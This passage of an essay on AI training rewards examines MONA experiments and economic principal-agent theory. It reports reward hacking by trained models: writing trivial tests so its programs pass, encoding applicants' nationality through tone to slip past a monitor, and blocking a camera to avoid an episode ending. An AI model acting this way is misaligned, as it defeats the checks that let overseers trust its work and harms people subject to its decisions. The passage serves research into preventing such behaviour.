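In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the judge gives full marks to both thorough and trivial tests, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Over both steps, thorough tests earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial ones earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the policy gains nothing by making them either trivial or thorough.

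In the experiment, the ordinary policy learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on separate, high-quality ones. The MONA policy had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

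In the second environment, the policy rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. By design, the decision that earned the reward matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

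The ordinary policy rarely triggered the monitor, yet it made more rewarded decisions than it could have without knowing nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote approvingly of her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA policy scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

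The monitor's penalty may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary policy still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended. It became less consistent when the researchers added random errors to the approval. Letting it plan a few steps further ahead made up for this, and at some planning lengths it solved the task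 without blocking the camera.

MONA lowers performance because it also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer forecasting the value of each move would probably have rejected it. If the approval is an expert's true expected score from that point on, MONA performs at least as well as the expert, and with perfect forecasts it finds the best possible policy. In practice, the loss depends on how good the forecaster is. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred to monitor those more closely.

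### When hindsight is safe

MONA and hindsight ratings address different dangers. A false claim about a television takes only one message, so MONA would not prevent it if the overseer were the customer who believed the claim. Hindsight ratings would not prevent an agent from blocking the camera if the evaluator judged the outcome from the camera's picture. The cyberattack on Hugging Face described at the start would be another such case if the agents were after a better benchmark score.

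Farquhar and colleagues argue more strongly against using hindsight to evaluate very capable models. They cite a version of the loan task in which the approval came from a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the decision-maker read the rewritten application, and its decision determined the score. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this steered the frozen copy towards the rewarded decision.

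This is a failure of outcome-based feedback, but it only partly applies to the shop. The loan task's reward was itself wrong, since it favoured decisions that depended on nationality. In the shop, the chatbot could influence what the customer bought, but not whether the product had the required feature. Simulated outcomes are much safer when they come from a record that measures what the developer wants and that the policy can't edit or bypass through persuasion.

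Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The policy can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the policy continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
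| Consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate the step highly |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The policy may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the policy finish the task in a simulator | The policy can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the policy finish the task in reality | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

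They expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. Liang and colleagues' method is closest to the fourth, because a simulated customer completes the interaction. *CollabLLM* used simulated later turns to score clarifying questions, which is closer to the fifth.

Hindsight therefore suits tasks such as shopping, booking and factual advice, where the outcome arrives soon and someone other than the policy records it. Forecasts suit long tasks in which the agent can alter the systems that measure its success, especially if a rare undetected failure would be very harmful. Neither method works well for advice with slow or vague consequences. Immediate ratings encourage flattery, and the outcome comes too late to train on. A developer could instead ask an independent expert to forecast the outcome, someone who has access to the facts and doesn't share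 the user's reasons to be pleased. Comparing the expert's earlier forecasts with what happened would show how far to trust the expert. However, repeatedly retraining the forecaster on the same policy's results would gradually make the reward depend on outcomes again.

### Why an employer might want more information

Economists have long studied what an employer should observe about a worker whose effort is hidden. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), the employer sees the result x of an effort a and considers paying attention to a further signal y. The signal is worthless only if the probability of seeing x and y together can be written as

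f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

In that case, anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about the effort from y. Any free signal that does add information about the effort, however noisy, allows a contract that both sides prefer to one that ignores the signal. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says economists believe this to be the most robust result in the field.

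One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the employer can find out whether a part outside the repairman's control caused a breakdown, a better contract pays him more in those cases. An evaluator who learns that a guest's stay went badly should likewise find out whether the assistant chose a poor hotel or the hotel flooded after the booking, because otherwise the evaluator might penalize a good decision.

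In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), Holmström returned to the principle and concluded that pay should also depend on valuable information that arrives late. This supports giving the evaluator hindsight, but the theory's assumptions only partly fit a trained model. The worker in the theory dislikes both effort and risk, and extra signals help because they reduce the risk needed to motivate effort. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it is risk-neutral. For a risk-neutral worker, Holmström explains, pay based on the result alone is enough. For a trained model, extra signals are probably useful mainly because a less noisy reward needs fewer training examples, or because the developer can't measure the full result.

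The theorem also assumes that the employer uses the signal as well as possible. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help if the contract can take only a limited form. AI judges often make poor use of extra information, as the tests with web agents showed.

A more serious difference is that effort in this theory is a single quantity that affects the signal in a fixed way, while a policy may be able to change the signal directly. For example, the number of boxes the camera records stops being informative about an agent's work once the agent learns to block the camera.

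### Effort follows measurement

Holmstrom and Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that workers' tendency to shift effort towards measurable tasks can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output. MONA similarly leaves a measured outcome out of the reward to protect something the measurement misses.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* turns this shift of effort into a formula for trained models. Let w be how much the developer values some aspect of quality, r its weight in the evaluator's score, and λ the degree to which the score drives the policy's behaviour. The index of distortion is

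D = λ × r/w + (1 − λ) for an aspect that the evaluator measures

D = 1 − λ for one that it does not

Suppose a developer values accuracy and honesty equally, but the evaluator measures only accuracy, with r equal to w and λ at 0.5. Then D is 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for honesty. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the policy divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these numbers, giving 80% to accuracy and 20% to honesty instead of half to each. Total quality falls by about 5%. The loss would be greater if the policy put more weight on its score.

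The paper also argues that tools make the problem worse. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and ten tools have 45 pairs while a hundred have 4,950. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that the evaluator measures approaches zero. But this assumes that every aspect of quality needs its own check. A confirmed hotel booking shows in one step that the search, the form and the payment all worked. This is a practical reason to look at outcomes.

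The assumption of a fixed budget of effort is also doubtful for a trained model. Some aspects of quality compete for space because a response has a limited length, but others can improve together. Liang and colleagues trained their hindsight chatbot only on the shop, yet its average score on a test of made-up claims rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate ratings left the score at 0.43. In this case, rewarding useful product advice seems to have encouraged accuracy elsewhere too.

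### Seeing the action without the consequence

Giving the evaluator more information can also make an agent behave worse. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an agent did and seeing the result. In his example, an adviser must judge whether the situation is A or B, which are equally likely. Half of all advisers are able. An able adviser always recognises A but can only guess in B, while a poor adviser guesses in both. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and want their employer to think they are able.

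Able advisers get a private signal of A more often than other advisers do, so an adviser who gets A has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one who gets B. If the employer sees both the advice and the result, every adviser therefore has a reason to answer A, whatever their signal, and the advice is right only half the time. If the employer sees only whether the advice was right, advisers do best by following their signals, and they are right 62.5% of the time.

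Hiding the advice helps only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able advisers could also recognise B at least three-quarters of the time, the employer would do better to see the advice. Prat also shows that observing actions becomes safer as the employer becomes more likely to learn their consequences.

A MONA overseer sees an agent's actions but not their consequences, and this arrangement most encourages the agent to do what a competent agent is expected to do. MONA's designers accept this conformity because they want the policy to take only steps that the overseer can recognise as sensible. The rejection of AlphaGo's move 37 shows the same effect in a case where conforming means giving up a better move.

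Prat's result depends on the employer being unable to sign a long-term contract that ties pay to outcomes, so the adviser is motivated only by reputation. A developer can fix the reward before training begins, so a policy scored strictly on correct answers has no reputational incentive. But a judge that rates how expert or careful a response looks restores that incentive. The policy may then learn to give the answer expected of an expert, even when its own evidence supports a different one.

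Seeing the consequences doesn't always help either. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that it can make an expert's decisions worse when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a serious illness, and a doctor loses 20 points for missing it and 1 point for treating a healthy patient. Treating everyone loses 0.9 points per patient on average, and treating nobody loses 2. But a doctor who treats nobody is right 90% of the time. An evaluator that sees the outcomes and counts correct diagnoses would train a medical assistant to miss the illness, so the score has to reflect how much harm each mistake does.
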